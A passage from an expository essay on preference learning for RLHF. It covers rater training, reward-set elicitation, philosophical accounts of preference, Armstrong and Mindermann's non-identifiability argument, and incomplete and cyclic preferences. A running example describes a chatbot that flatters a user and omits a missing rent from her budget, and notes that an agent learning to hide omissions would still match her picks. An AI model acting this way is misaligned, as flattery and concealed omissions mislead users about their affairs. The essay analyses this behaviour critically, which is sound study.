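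A program given exactly what she could see, and what she believed about the rest, can correct for some of this. But if two journeys always look the same to her and she thinks them equally likely, her answers can't show which one she prefers. Giving the journeys returns of 10 and 4 produces the same average as giving them 4 and 10, so both fit all her answers, however many comparisons of the same kind she makes.

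### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

All these proposals change the model to fit the person. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead tests three ways of getting people to answer according to a chosen model: showing them the partial return or regret of each segment, training them to apply the model, and changing only the wording of the question.

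Showing people the numbers and training them both produced answers that closely followed the chosen model, whether partial return or regret. But when people had to apply their training in a new domain, one of the two models had no detectable influence on their answers, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Changing the question moved answers towards the chosen model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

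The first method can't be used in practice because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the program is trying to learn. It is still useful for testing whether people can follow a model when they have the information it requires. Training and wording can be used in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a program assuming partial return could learn good reward functions from people trained to judge regret. They suggest that the program was learning an advantage function.

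Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how a person uses her reward function to answer, without changing the function itself. This distinction is coherent. If half the people in a survey report their height in inches and half in centimetres, telling everyone to use centimetres changes many answers without changing anyone's height. In the same way, asking someone to judge the decision instead of the outcome can remove an ambiguity from her answers without changing her preferences.

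However, the experiments held the reward fixed, so they show that training can change answers while the ordering stays the same, but not that it leaves a person's own ordering unchanged. Someone who spends an hour learning to ignore bad luck may start to mind accidents less. Researchers could check by asking her about complete journeys, or about her break-even risk, before and after the training. If those answers stay the same, it is more likely that only her way of answering has changed.

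Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people adjust their answers when they think a learning system will use them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that answers are better understood as survey measurements than as direct observations of stable preferences. No wording of the questions is neutral, so in practice it matters whether the engineer knows how the chosen wording affects what people report.

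### Keeping every reward that fits

A program usually outputs the single reward function that fits best, which hides how much the answers leave open. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) keep the whole set. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable outcomes, such as travel time and collisions. Let *x* list a trajectory's outcomes and *w* the weights. If the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂, then

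$$w\cdot\big(x(\tau_1) - x(\tau_2)\big) \ge 0$$

Each answer cuts away the weights that disagree with it, and the rest remain possible.

For the car, let each arrival be worth 10 and each crash *c*. Suppose the person says that nine arrivals don't make up for a crash but ninety-nine do. Then *c* lies between −990 and −90. The most useful next question is whether 54 arrivals and one crash would be better than staying parked throughout, because it tests a value near the middle of this range. If she says yes, *c* is above −540; otherwise it is below. After ten such questions, the range is less than 1 wide. Her answers show the strength of her preference because the outcomes add up, even though the answers contain no mistakes and involve no gambles.

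With more outcomes, the range becomes a region with many dimensions. Shi and Knox use established methods from convex optimization to find questions that cut this region roughly in half. They invent the trajectories for each question instead of choosing them from a dataset. The method needs on the order of *n* log κ questions, where *n* is the number of outcomes and κ grows with the precision required. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method on people.

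Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, because the program only asks questions that earlier answers leave open. But this also makes errors hard to detect. Suppose her true value of *c* is −190 and she mistakenly says no to the question about 54 arrivals. The range becomes −990 to −540, which permanently excludes the true value. If she answers every later question correctly, the program will converge on −540. An engineer might notice that every later answer moves the range toward −540, but repeating the first question would be a simpler check.

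Even while the range is wide, we can tell from the set which decisions the answers settle. If *c* is between −990 and −90, every remaining reward function favours setting off when the chance of a crash is below 1% and staying parked when it is above 10%. Between these limits, some favour setting off and others favour staying parked, so the car has reason to ask her or to stay parked. An agent that makes a choice favoured by every reward function in the set matches the person's preference, provided that her own reward function is in the set. It may not be if she cares about something missing from the list of outcomes, or if she was answering a different question from the one assumed in the model.

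## What counts as a person's preference

Every model of how people answer assumes that a person already has a preference ordering and treats her answers as evidence of it. Papers usually introduce this ordering in a single phrase. Dandekar and colleagues refer to "the ground-truth reward function, from which preferences are generated". *UBP2* interprets the true reward as "a latent utility function that generates preferences". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sometimes treats each annotator as having an "unobserved implicit reward function". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explicitly lists the reward function's existence as an assumption, then describes how people violate it.

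None of these phrases identifies a fact about the person that would make one reward function hers rather than another. It is also unclear whether the reward describes the person or the response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the latent reward "captures relative response quality", which sounds like a property of the response, whereas an implicit reward function belongs to the annotator.

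The problem doesn't arise in simulations. The experiments in *UBP2* generate the "human" answers from the environment's own reward, so anyone can read the true reward in the code. Nobody can inspect a person's true reward this way, if one exists. *UBP2* acknowledges that comparisons can't identify the true reward, and it studies a proxy that would produce the same answers. But this still assumes that something in the person produces those answers.

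### Five candidates

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the first. On this view, preferring *x* to *y* means being disposed to choose *x* when both are available. Preferences in this sense are the human counterpart of an agent's choice ordering.

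The training loop records answers to comparison questions, which differ slightly from choices. A rater who marks one reply as better doesn't have to use it. An engineer can also ask about things that nobody can choose, such as whether honesty matters more than tact. If answers count as preferences, then preferring *x* to *y* means saying so when asked.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a judgement based on everything the person considers relevant, including taste, duty and habit. He argues against identifying preference with choice. A person's choices depend on her beliefs as well as her preferences, so an observer can infer the wrong preference from a choice. For example, Romeo drinks the poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, but he doesn't prefer death to a life with her.

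Such a judgement can rest on ignorance or haste. The economist John Harsanyi therefore distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

The remaining candidate for what counts as a person's preference is what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. Economists had often used "preference" for both what people choose and what makes them better off, and Amartya Sen separated the two in essays of 1973 and 1977. He pointed out that people sometimes choose an option they believe is worse for them than another available option, which he called commitment. Someone who votes for a tax that will cost her more than it brings her may be making no mistake, even though her choice and her welfare rank the options differently.

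Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference in the mathematical sense is just an ordering of two options, which could equally represent a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgement. The matching conditions are similarly general, because any of the five candidates could supply a total preorder and the theorems would hold for it. An engineer therefore can't use the mathematics to choose among the candidates.

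### Two replies about a budget

Suppose a woman who plans to open a café asks a chatbot to comment on her budget, and it shows her two replies. One praises the budget and misses that she left out the rent. The other bluntly points out the omission. She picks the flattering reply, as she does with most such pairs. When asked what she wants from a chatbot, she says that accuracy matters more than kindness. If she learned that the rent was missing, she would regret her pick.

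Professional data labellers can behave similarly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand.

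If her preferences are her dispositions to choose, she prefers flattery, and a matching agent flatters her. An agent that learned to hide its omissions better would match her just as well. A defender of revealed preference could reply that nobody told her the flattering reply left out the rent, and that she would presumably have chosen the accurate one if they had. That seems right, but it means her choices give a definite ordering only once someone has decided how to describe the options.

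Her answers conflict. She says the flattering reply is better when asked about this pair, but says accuracy is better when asked to compare accuracy with flattery. A more specific question might not help, because she might still pick the flattering reply if an engineer asked which one was more accurate. If her answers define her preference, a matching agent has to reproduce her answers to one particular question, including her mistakes, and the engineer has to choose that question.

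Hausman's reading does better at explaining why she picks one thing and says another. Suppose she gives accuracy a weight of 3 and pleasantness a weight of 1. The flattering reply has a pleasantness of 2 and the blunt one has 0. The blunt reply has an accuracy of 1, and since she hasn't noticed the missing rent, she thinks the flattering one does too. In her eyes the scores are

$$\text{flattering: } 1\times 2 + 3\times 1 = 5, \qquad \text{blunt: } 1\times 0 + 3\times 1 = 3$$

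The flattering reply's accuracy is really 0, so by her own weights it scores only 2, and the blunt reply is better. Her picks and her statement then express the same evaluation, combined with a false belief. To match it, an agent would have to learn her weights and apply them to the facts as they are. (This takes her at her word. She may also say that accuracy matters because it sounds respectable.)

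Her informed preference is for the blunt reply, since she would regret picking the other. To match that preference, an agent has to work out what she would think if she knew what it knows. In this case it could tell her about the rent and ask again. But reflection in general may have no single result to predict. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments about the rational answer to a well-known decision problem. Some of them changed their minds, so what a person prefers on reflection may depend on who argues with her and in what order.

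Which reply is better for her depends on its consequences. If she hasn't yet signed the lease, the blunt reply could save her a lot of money. If she has signed it, can change nothing and has to get through her opening night, the flattering reply may be better for her, even if she would rather know the truth. To match her welfare, an agent needs an account of what makes a life go well, and it may have to act against both her statements and her considered wishes.

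### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

The engineer sees only her picks, and other people could have made the same ones. Suppose a second woman notices the missing rent but cares less about accuracy, with a weight of 1.5 for pleasantness and 1 for accuracy. The flattering reply scores 3 for her and the blunt one 1. The gap is 2 for both women, so under the Bradley–Terry model each picks the flattering reply 88% of the time, though only the first would regret it.

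Armstrong and Mindermann show how general this problem is. They suppose that an observer knows a person's policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible state. They describe her as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* represents what she wants, and the planner *p* is the decision procedure, including its biases, that turns those wants into behaviour. A pair fits the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

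The first premise is that a person's behaviour, described by her policy π, is compatible with every reward function. For any reward function *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and always outputs π. The proof is trivial, but it follows that whatever policy an agent adopts to serve her, some reward function compatible with everything she does gives the agent at least half the maximum possible regret.

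When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They argue that no pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the data can be much simpler than π, because applying *p* to *R* produces π.

They then point out that some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum, since a few lines of code are enough to build them from π:

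- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else

Another premise is that if a planner and reward function (*p*, *R*) fit, so does the opposite pair (−*p*, −*R*), which takes hardly any more code to write down. The planner −*p* does with any reward function what *p* would do with the negative of that function, so the two minus signs cancel. Under the second pair, the person wants the reverse of everything they want under the first and is systematically bad at getting it.

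The last premise is that the intended pair, which people would recognize as a fair account of her wants and failings, is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and argue for it informally. An account of her failings has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgements sometimes change from one occasion to the next. A fair account would therefore contain information that her behaviour doesn't.

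They conclude that an observer who favors simplicity would choose one of the absurd pairs. That conclusion depends on the conjecture, but the point about opposites doesn't, because the negative of the intended pair is about as complex as the intended pair itself.

Small differences in length can matter, because under the standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. Ten extra bits would make a pair about a thousand times less likely. But a programmer can turn a planner that looks for the highest value into one that looks for the lowest by changing a single word, so the difference in length may be very small. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running time, which don't remove the absurd pairs, and rules that require the planner and the reward to be similarly complex, which exclude those three but allow others.

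### A rational and an anti-rational reading

The problem already appears with two actions. Suppose the café owner always picks the flattering reply.

| Reading | Reward for flattering | Reward for blunt | Her decision rule | Her pick | Better reply for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the highest reward | Flattering | Flattering |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest reward | Flattering | Blunt |
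| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always take the flattering one | Flattering | Either |

All three readings predict her picks perfectly. If the agent acts on the rational reading and the anti-rational one is true, it gives her the worse reply every time. Watching her in new situations won't show which reading is true, because an anti-rational planner with a reversed reward can account for those choices too. This is worse than not knowing whether a crash returns −50 or −100, because the agent could learn that from her decisions on a few icy roads.

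Nor does it help if her picks vary. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley–Terry model in which each rater has a parameter α that can be negative:

$$P(x \succ y) = \text{logistic}\big(\alpha\,(s_x - s_y)\big)$$

With α = 1 and a score gap of 2, the rater picks *x* 88% of the time, and the same is true with α = −1 and a gap of −2. If several raters share one set of scores, fitting the model can reveal that some of them answer in reverse compared with the rest. But changing the sign of every α and every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't show which group tends to pick the lower-scored option.

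### Ruling out the wrong readings

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they couldn't have got from observation alone, not that nobody can know what other people want. They call these shared assumptions normative assumptions. One might be that people usually get closer to what they want when they have longer to think. This excludes the anti-rational reading, on which more thought would only help the café owner find the worse reply.

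Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more systematic assumption called resource rationality, which explains apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A program that assumes this gives more weight to decisions that people made after long deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann had thought this idea extremely difficult to put into practice, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. That second objection applies to versions based on which habits benefited our ancestors, but it is weaker against a version that assumes only that thinking takes time and effort.

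Evidence about how a person decides can also help identify their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand against Bob, who is behaving very confidently. She calls his bet. If she wants his money, she estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to lose because she is trying to seduce him, she estimates the chance from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below one half. The action is the same, but someone who could inspect her decision procedure could tell which she wanted. They would still have to know that a given variable in the procedure, or a given pattern in Alice's brain, represents her chance of winning.

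The most obvious evidence of people's preferences is what they say. But speech is behaviour too, and on an anti-rational reading, the café owner's praise of accuracy can be one more thing she does to get what she doesn't want. Her words count as evidence only if we make the very modest assumption that she is trying to tell the truth. The argument shows that an engineer has to assume something, but not that all assumptions are equally good.

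In practice, it is harder to decide between readings that are all reasonable, like those of the two women with the same picks. Economists have known about a version of this problem since the 1990s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy alone doesn't determine a person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs. Researchers can sometimes solve this by treating one of the unknowns as given. If a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, her choice of serve can reveal her beliefs. An engineer trying to learn the café owner's rewards can't treat them as given, so he would need to learn her beliefs from another source. He could ask her, before mentioning the rent, whether she thinks the flattering reply has covered everything.

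Even a correct account of how someone decides may not be enough to infer their preferences from their behaviour. Research on human behaviour suggests that people discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them especially impatient about the very near future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the behaviour of people who discount this way generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that is best by their own reward.

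### Preferences made on the spot

So far, the difficulty has been to find out which ordering a person has. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two American psychologists, raised the possibility that before the question there is often nothing to find. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they asked 173 students to choose between two bets in each of six pairs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two are worth almost the same:

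$$0.99\times 4 - 0.01\times 1 = 3.95, \qquad 0.33\times 16 - 0.67\times 2 = 3.94$$

Later, the students looked at the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, so their prices implied the opposite preference from their choices. Choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher was rare, and 144 of the students never did it, so carelessness can't be the main explanation.

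In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money to try to discredit it, but the reversals persisted. Slovic later suggested that people adapt their judgement to the form of the answer, focusing more on the amounts a bet can win when they have to name an amount of money, and more on the chances when they have to choose.

If an engineer tries to learn one of these students' reward functions, a program that learns from the student's choices will give the safe bet a higher return than the long shot, and one that learns from her prices will do the opposite. Collecting more data of either kind only makes the program more confident. Whitfill and Slocum's respondents also named amounts of money, but for swapping one response for the other. They therefore compared the two directly, which makes a reversal of order less likely. The sizes of the amounts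 could still depend partly on the form of the question.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so that choosing, rating and pricing give different results. People also view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking for a preference helps to form it. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert acknowledges that RLHF assumes human preferences exist. He notes that some researchers doubt this and regard talk of preferences as a convenient summary of habits, norms and duties.

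The students may have had a definite ordering that pricing measured badly. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found some support for this in 1990 by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from inconsistent choices. In most of the others, people had priced the long shot higher than a sum they would have taken in its place. This suggests that the prices were wrong, but only if choices are the standard for what a person prefers, which is also in doubt.

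It also matters that the two bets were worth almost the same, since no change of wording will lead many people to rank a crash above a safe arrival. Similarly, Kanwal and Tran report that choosing an option tends to raise people's opinion of it, mostly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. So before anyone asks, there may well be a fact about which option a person prefers when the difference is large, but no such fact in many cases where it is small.

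Dispositions to choose and dispositions to answer still exist before the question is asked, but each way of asking now has its own ordering. This is a bigger problem for Hausman's total evaluation, which was supposed to be the single judgement behind all of these orderings. The student still has an informed preference if, on seeing that her choice and her prices conflict, she would settle on the same bet regardless of which one the researcher discussed last.

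### The case against preferences as the target

People may construct preferences when they need them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think they do so from reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards such as honesty or beauty, then weighs these against each other as far as she can, and then decides. A record of her decisions leaves out most of this. For example, it shows that the café owner picked the flattering reply, but not whether she thought it was honest.

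They use the model to criticize what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which they break down into four theses:

1. Human behaviour approximately maximizes the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. To be rational is to maximize expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible.
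4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

They challenge the first thesis by arguing that people systematically depart from optimal choice, and by raising the familiar objection that some values share no common scale. They challenge the second by arguing that an agent can be rational without maximizing expected utility. They add that expected utility theory doesn't restrict which preferences are acceptable, so a person who consistently wants to hurt others still meets its requirements. The fourth thesis raises separate problems about combining different people's preference orderings.

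Preference-based reinforcement learning takes the third thesis as its aim, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that its methods don't fit that thesis. Raters usually compare replies by a given criterion, such as how well each one follows the instructions. They are judging whether a reply is good of its kind, not saying what they want for themselves, just as a vegetarian can fairly judge a steak competition. On this view, the program learns about a standard for good replies from the raters' answers, not a "true reward function" in the rater's head. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the same interpretation of RLHF.

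On this account, engineers also go wrong when they mistake one kind of preference for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users, when asked, say they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. That answer is a reasonable measure of what they would enjoy, but many of them might think, all things considered, that such a model shouldn't exist.

Their alternative is to align each system with norms suited to its role. A system with a narrow task should meet the criteria for that task, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what the person values. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the choice without pretending to know the answer. It respects the values behind her requests, but it also considers other people's interests, so it may refuse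 to help her harm someone. It would tell the café owner about the rent because that is part of advising someone well, regardless of what she has picked before.

Much of the formal theory still applies when a norm defines what the agent's preferences should match. If the norm ranks trajectories or policies, an engineer can check whether the agent's ordering agrees with that ranking, using the same conditions and distance measures. The person's answers are then evidence about the norm. Some norms leave options unranked, as the ideal of a good assistant does for hard choices, and conditions that assume a complete ordering then no longer apply.

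Rodemann and colleagues also want to replace observed behaviour as the target, in their case with axioms that people set in advance, because, they argue, people are reasonably good at defining rational axioms but rather bad at acting on them. Axioms of rationality alone are not enough, since transitivity doesn't determine whether accuracy matters more than kindness. Someone has to add more substantive rules, and people will disagree about them.

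Defenders of preferences as the target can point out that even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade off quality against cost or time against comfort. These critics' ideal assistant also has to learn what each user wants, so it will need the methods they criticize for much of its work.

A defender can also ask where the norms come from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. But when people judge one norm better than another, they are expressing a preference between them. An engineer still has to decide whether to count people's votes, their considered judgements or what they would think if they were better informed.

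The flattering replies are a much stronger argument against matching a person's picks than against matching her informed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, mainly because people's values can change for reasons unrelated to learning more.

The objection about harmful wants is harder to answer. A man who wants to ruin his neighbour may still want to after learning every relevant fact, and an agent that matches his preferences will help him. A defender can add a rule against harming third parties, but that rule is a norm that limits the preferences. This seems to settle the matter for most agents, since their actions affect other people. It leaves open what an agent should do when only the user is affected. If the café owner learns about the missing rent and still says that she wants nothing but praise, an agent that matches her informed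 preference will praise her. A good assistant is supposed to respect both her autonomy and her deeper values, but in this case the two principles require opposite responses.

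## People whose preferences are incomplete, cyclic or changing

The exact matching conditions require a person who can rank any two options, whose rankings contain no cycles, and who will still rank the options the same way when the agent acts. Few people meet all three requirements. Each requirement can fail while the other two hold, in which case the agent has to meet a different condition.

### Telling a tie from a gap

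Suppose a person can drive to work on the motorway, which is fast, or along the coast, which is slow and beautiful, and she prefers neither. She may be indifferent between the two routes, or she may have no ranking of them.

One way to find out is to improve one option slightly, for instance by making the motorway drive five minutes shorter. She prefers this improved drive *M*⁺ to the original *M*. If she were indifferent between *M* and the coast road *C*, transitivity would settle the remaining comparison:

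$$M \sim C \ \text{ and } \ M^{+} \succ M \quad\Rightarrow\quad M^{+} \succ C$$

If she still doesn't prefer the improved motorway drive to the coast road, she was never indifferent. (The improvement has to be one she notices and cares about, or her answer proves nothing.)

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to 1958, when R. Duncan Luce published it and credited Howard Raiffa. In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz in 1986, someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. A slightly better legal career still wouldn't seem better than the musical one, so the original two careers don't seem equally good either.

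Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument doesn't show whether a ranking is missing or vague. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does. On that view, one of the usual relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. Other philosophers think a definite ranking exists but we don't know enough to discover it. Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but argues that they can still be comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par".

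All these accounts are consistent with the same answers about the two roads, so an engineer can't choose between them by asking the person more questions of this kind. But the accounts differ on what an agent gets wrong if it ranks the coast road higher. If she has no ranking, the agent has added one. If her ranking is vague, the agent has picked one acceptable way of making it precise. If she has a definite ranking that she doesn't know, the agent may have it backwards.

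### Agreeing wherever she has a view

A reward-induced ordering is always complete, so it can't leave the motorway and the coast road unranked. Giving them equal returns doesn't help, because the improved motorway drive would then have a higher return than the coast road, and she doesn't rank those two either. So if her preferences are incomplete, no reward-induced ordering can match them exactly.

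The usual replacement is to require that the agent's ordering extend the human's, keeping every ranking she has and possibly adding others. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) defines an extension of a partial order as one in which *x* ≽ *y* whenever *x* ≽ *y* in the original. This condition is enough for partial orders, in which two different options never tie. Returns can tie, so an agent with a reward function must also strictly prefer *x* to *y* whenever she does. Otherwise a reward of zero for everything would meet the requirement, since it makes all options tie.

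Suppose she prefers success to crash but has no view about how staying parked compares with either. There are three ways to extend her ordering without ties:

- idle ≻ success ≻ crash
- success ≻ idle ≻ crash
- success ≻ crash ≻ idle

An agent with the first ordering never leaves home, and one with the third would rather crash than stay parked. Both satisfy the condition because neither contradicts any preference she has. The number of extensions grows quickly with the number of options. With ten options and one ranked pair, there are 1,814,400. Testing for extension is therefore a good way to find errors, as is Knox's unanimity condition, but it doesn't adequately describe what she wants from the agent.

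A stricter condition requires the agent to leave the same gaps. One can represent an incomplete ordering by several utility functions at once, which *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* calls a multi-utility:

$$x \succeq y \iff u_i(x) \ge u_i(y)\ \text{ for every } i$$

For the two roads, let *u*₁ measure speed and *u*₂ scenery. The motorway scores (8, 3) and the coast road (4, 7), so neither is at least as good as the other on both measures. The improved motorway drive scores (8.5, 3), which makes it better than the original but still not better than the coast road on both measures. Two utility functions can therefore represent this pattern of preferences, which a single utility function cannot.

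Each function can represent a separate value, such as speed, or, if "better" is vague, one acceptable way of making it precise. In the example with one ranked pair, the first and third extensions are enough, because the only ranking they share is success above crash, which is all she said.

An agent that represents a person's incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions (a multi-utility) can match them exactly, but it no longer has a best policy to aim for. Colaço Carr and colleagues assume a complete ordering when they guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Without completeness, the agent can only avoid dominated policies. A policy is dominated if another scores higher on at least one utility function and no lower on the rest. Several very different policies usually remain, and the agent must ask the person to choose among them or use some further rule.

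Incomplete preferences cause another problem when outcomes depend on chance. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) describes three ways to turn an ordering of outcomes into an ordering of gambles. The three ways give the same result if the ordering of outcomes is total, but can differ if it is partial.

For instance, suppose the best outcome is a drive that is both fast and scenic, the worst is a crash, and the motorway and the coast road fall in between, with neither ranked against the other. The first gamble gives a 50% chance of the best drive and a 50% chance of a crash. The second gives a 50% chance of the motorway and a 50% chance of the coast road. A simple rule compares, for each outcome, the chances of getting something at least as good. For the motorway, the chance is 50% under both gambles, because the coast road doesn't count as at least as good as the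 motorway. The same reasoning gives 50% for the coast road. For the best drive, the chance is 50% under the first gamble and zero under the second, so this rule favours the first gamble, despite the risk of a crash. A stricter rule also compares the chances of groups of outcomes, such as everything better than a crash. The chance of that group is 50% under the first gamble and 100% under the second, so neither gamble is better overall. Most people would want an agent to use the stricter rule.

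### Learning from "I can't compare these"

Training data rarely record where a person's preferences are incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply preference data usually have to choose between the options, a procedure it calls "flawed from the start". It adds that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look irrational.

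Suppose a driver picks at random between the motorway and the coast road, and also between a quicker motorway drive and the coast road, but picks the quicker motorway drive over the original 95% of the time. If each comparison appears equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that she will choose the quicker motorway drive over the coast road 66% of the time and over the original 79% of the time. The first figure should be 50%, and the second understates her firm preference for the quicker motorway drive.

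Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as a fourth answer, alongside the two preferences and a tie. They assume that a person has a known number of objectives and a utility for each. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first trajectory's advantage on each. Every answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score:

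| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Second is better | −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ\|δ₁ − δ₂\|/√2 + β |

The last score is high when each drive is better on a different objective. If α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts that she will call the motorway and the coast road incomparable 98% of the time. Improving the motorway drive barely changes this. If one drive scores 3 higher on both objectives, the model predicts that she will prefer it 84% of the time.

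Even unlimited answers don't fully determine the utilities. Suppose δ₁ = 4 and δ₂ = −2, so that neither trajectory is better on both counts. These values lie 3 above and 3 below their average of 1. We can shrink those deviations to a fifth, which gives 1.6 and 0.4, and multiply γ by five to compensate. The model still predicts exactly the same answers, including "incomparable" 92% of the time, but the first trajectory is now better on both counts. We therefore can't tell from her answers whether she has no ranking or has one but seldom reports it.

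Drago and colleagues handle this by fixing γ at a value at least as high as the person's true one. With two objectives, the learned ordering then keeps all her rankings and may add others. Every policy that is best under some weighting of the learned utilities is also best under some weighting of hers, but the program may miss some policies she would consider. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers, and the guarantees are weaker.

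Drago and colleagues also prove that no model with the right behaviour in extreme cases makes the fitting problem convex, so a standard algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best. They illustrate their results in a grid world but don't test whether people use the fourth answer as the model assumes. They also set aside the possibility that a rater chooses it because she is tired or the clip is unclear.

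### Choices that go round in a circle

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to make people choose in a circle:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Someone who ignores such small differences will pick the larger prize, choosing *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *e*. But the difference in chance between *a* and *e* is easy to see, so she may choose *e* over *a*.

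Tversky gave a preliminary test to 18 Harvard students and selected eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each then compared every pair 20 times over five sessions. Most of the eight usually chose in the predicted cycle. Because he had selected them for this tendency, the experiment shows that cycles can occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

Later researchers questioned whether even Tversky's students had cyclic preferences. A person with a transitive ordering will sometimes give cyclic answers by mistake. If three options have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a cycle about 13% of the time. These mistaken cycles are equally likely to go in either direction, whereas Tversky's students tended to cycle in one direction. But with only 20 answers per pair, such a tendency can also arise by chance. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his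 data with a more suitable test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students.

A person's ranking may also vary from one moment to the next. Suppose she is equally likely to have any of three rankings when she answers: *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* or *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b*. She then picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* two thirds of the time each. Her majority choices form a cycle, but she never has cyclic preferences. (Groups of voters can produce the same pattern.)

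There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices around the circle, so for any mixture of transitive rankings

$$P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c) + P(c \succ a) \le 2$$

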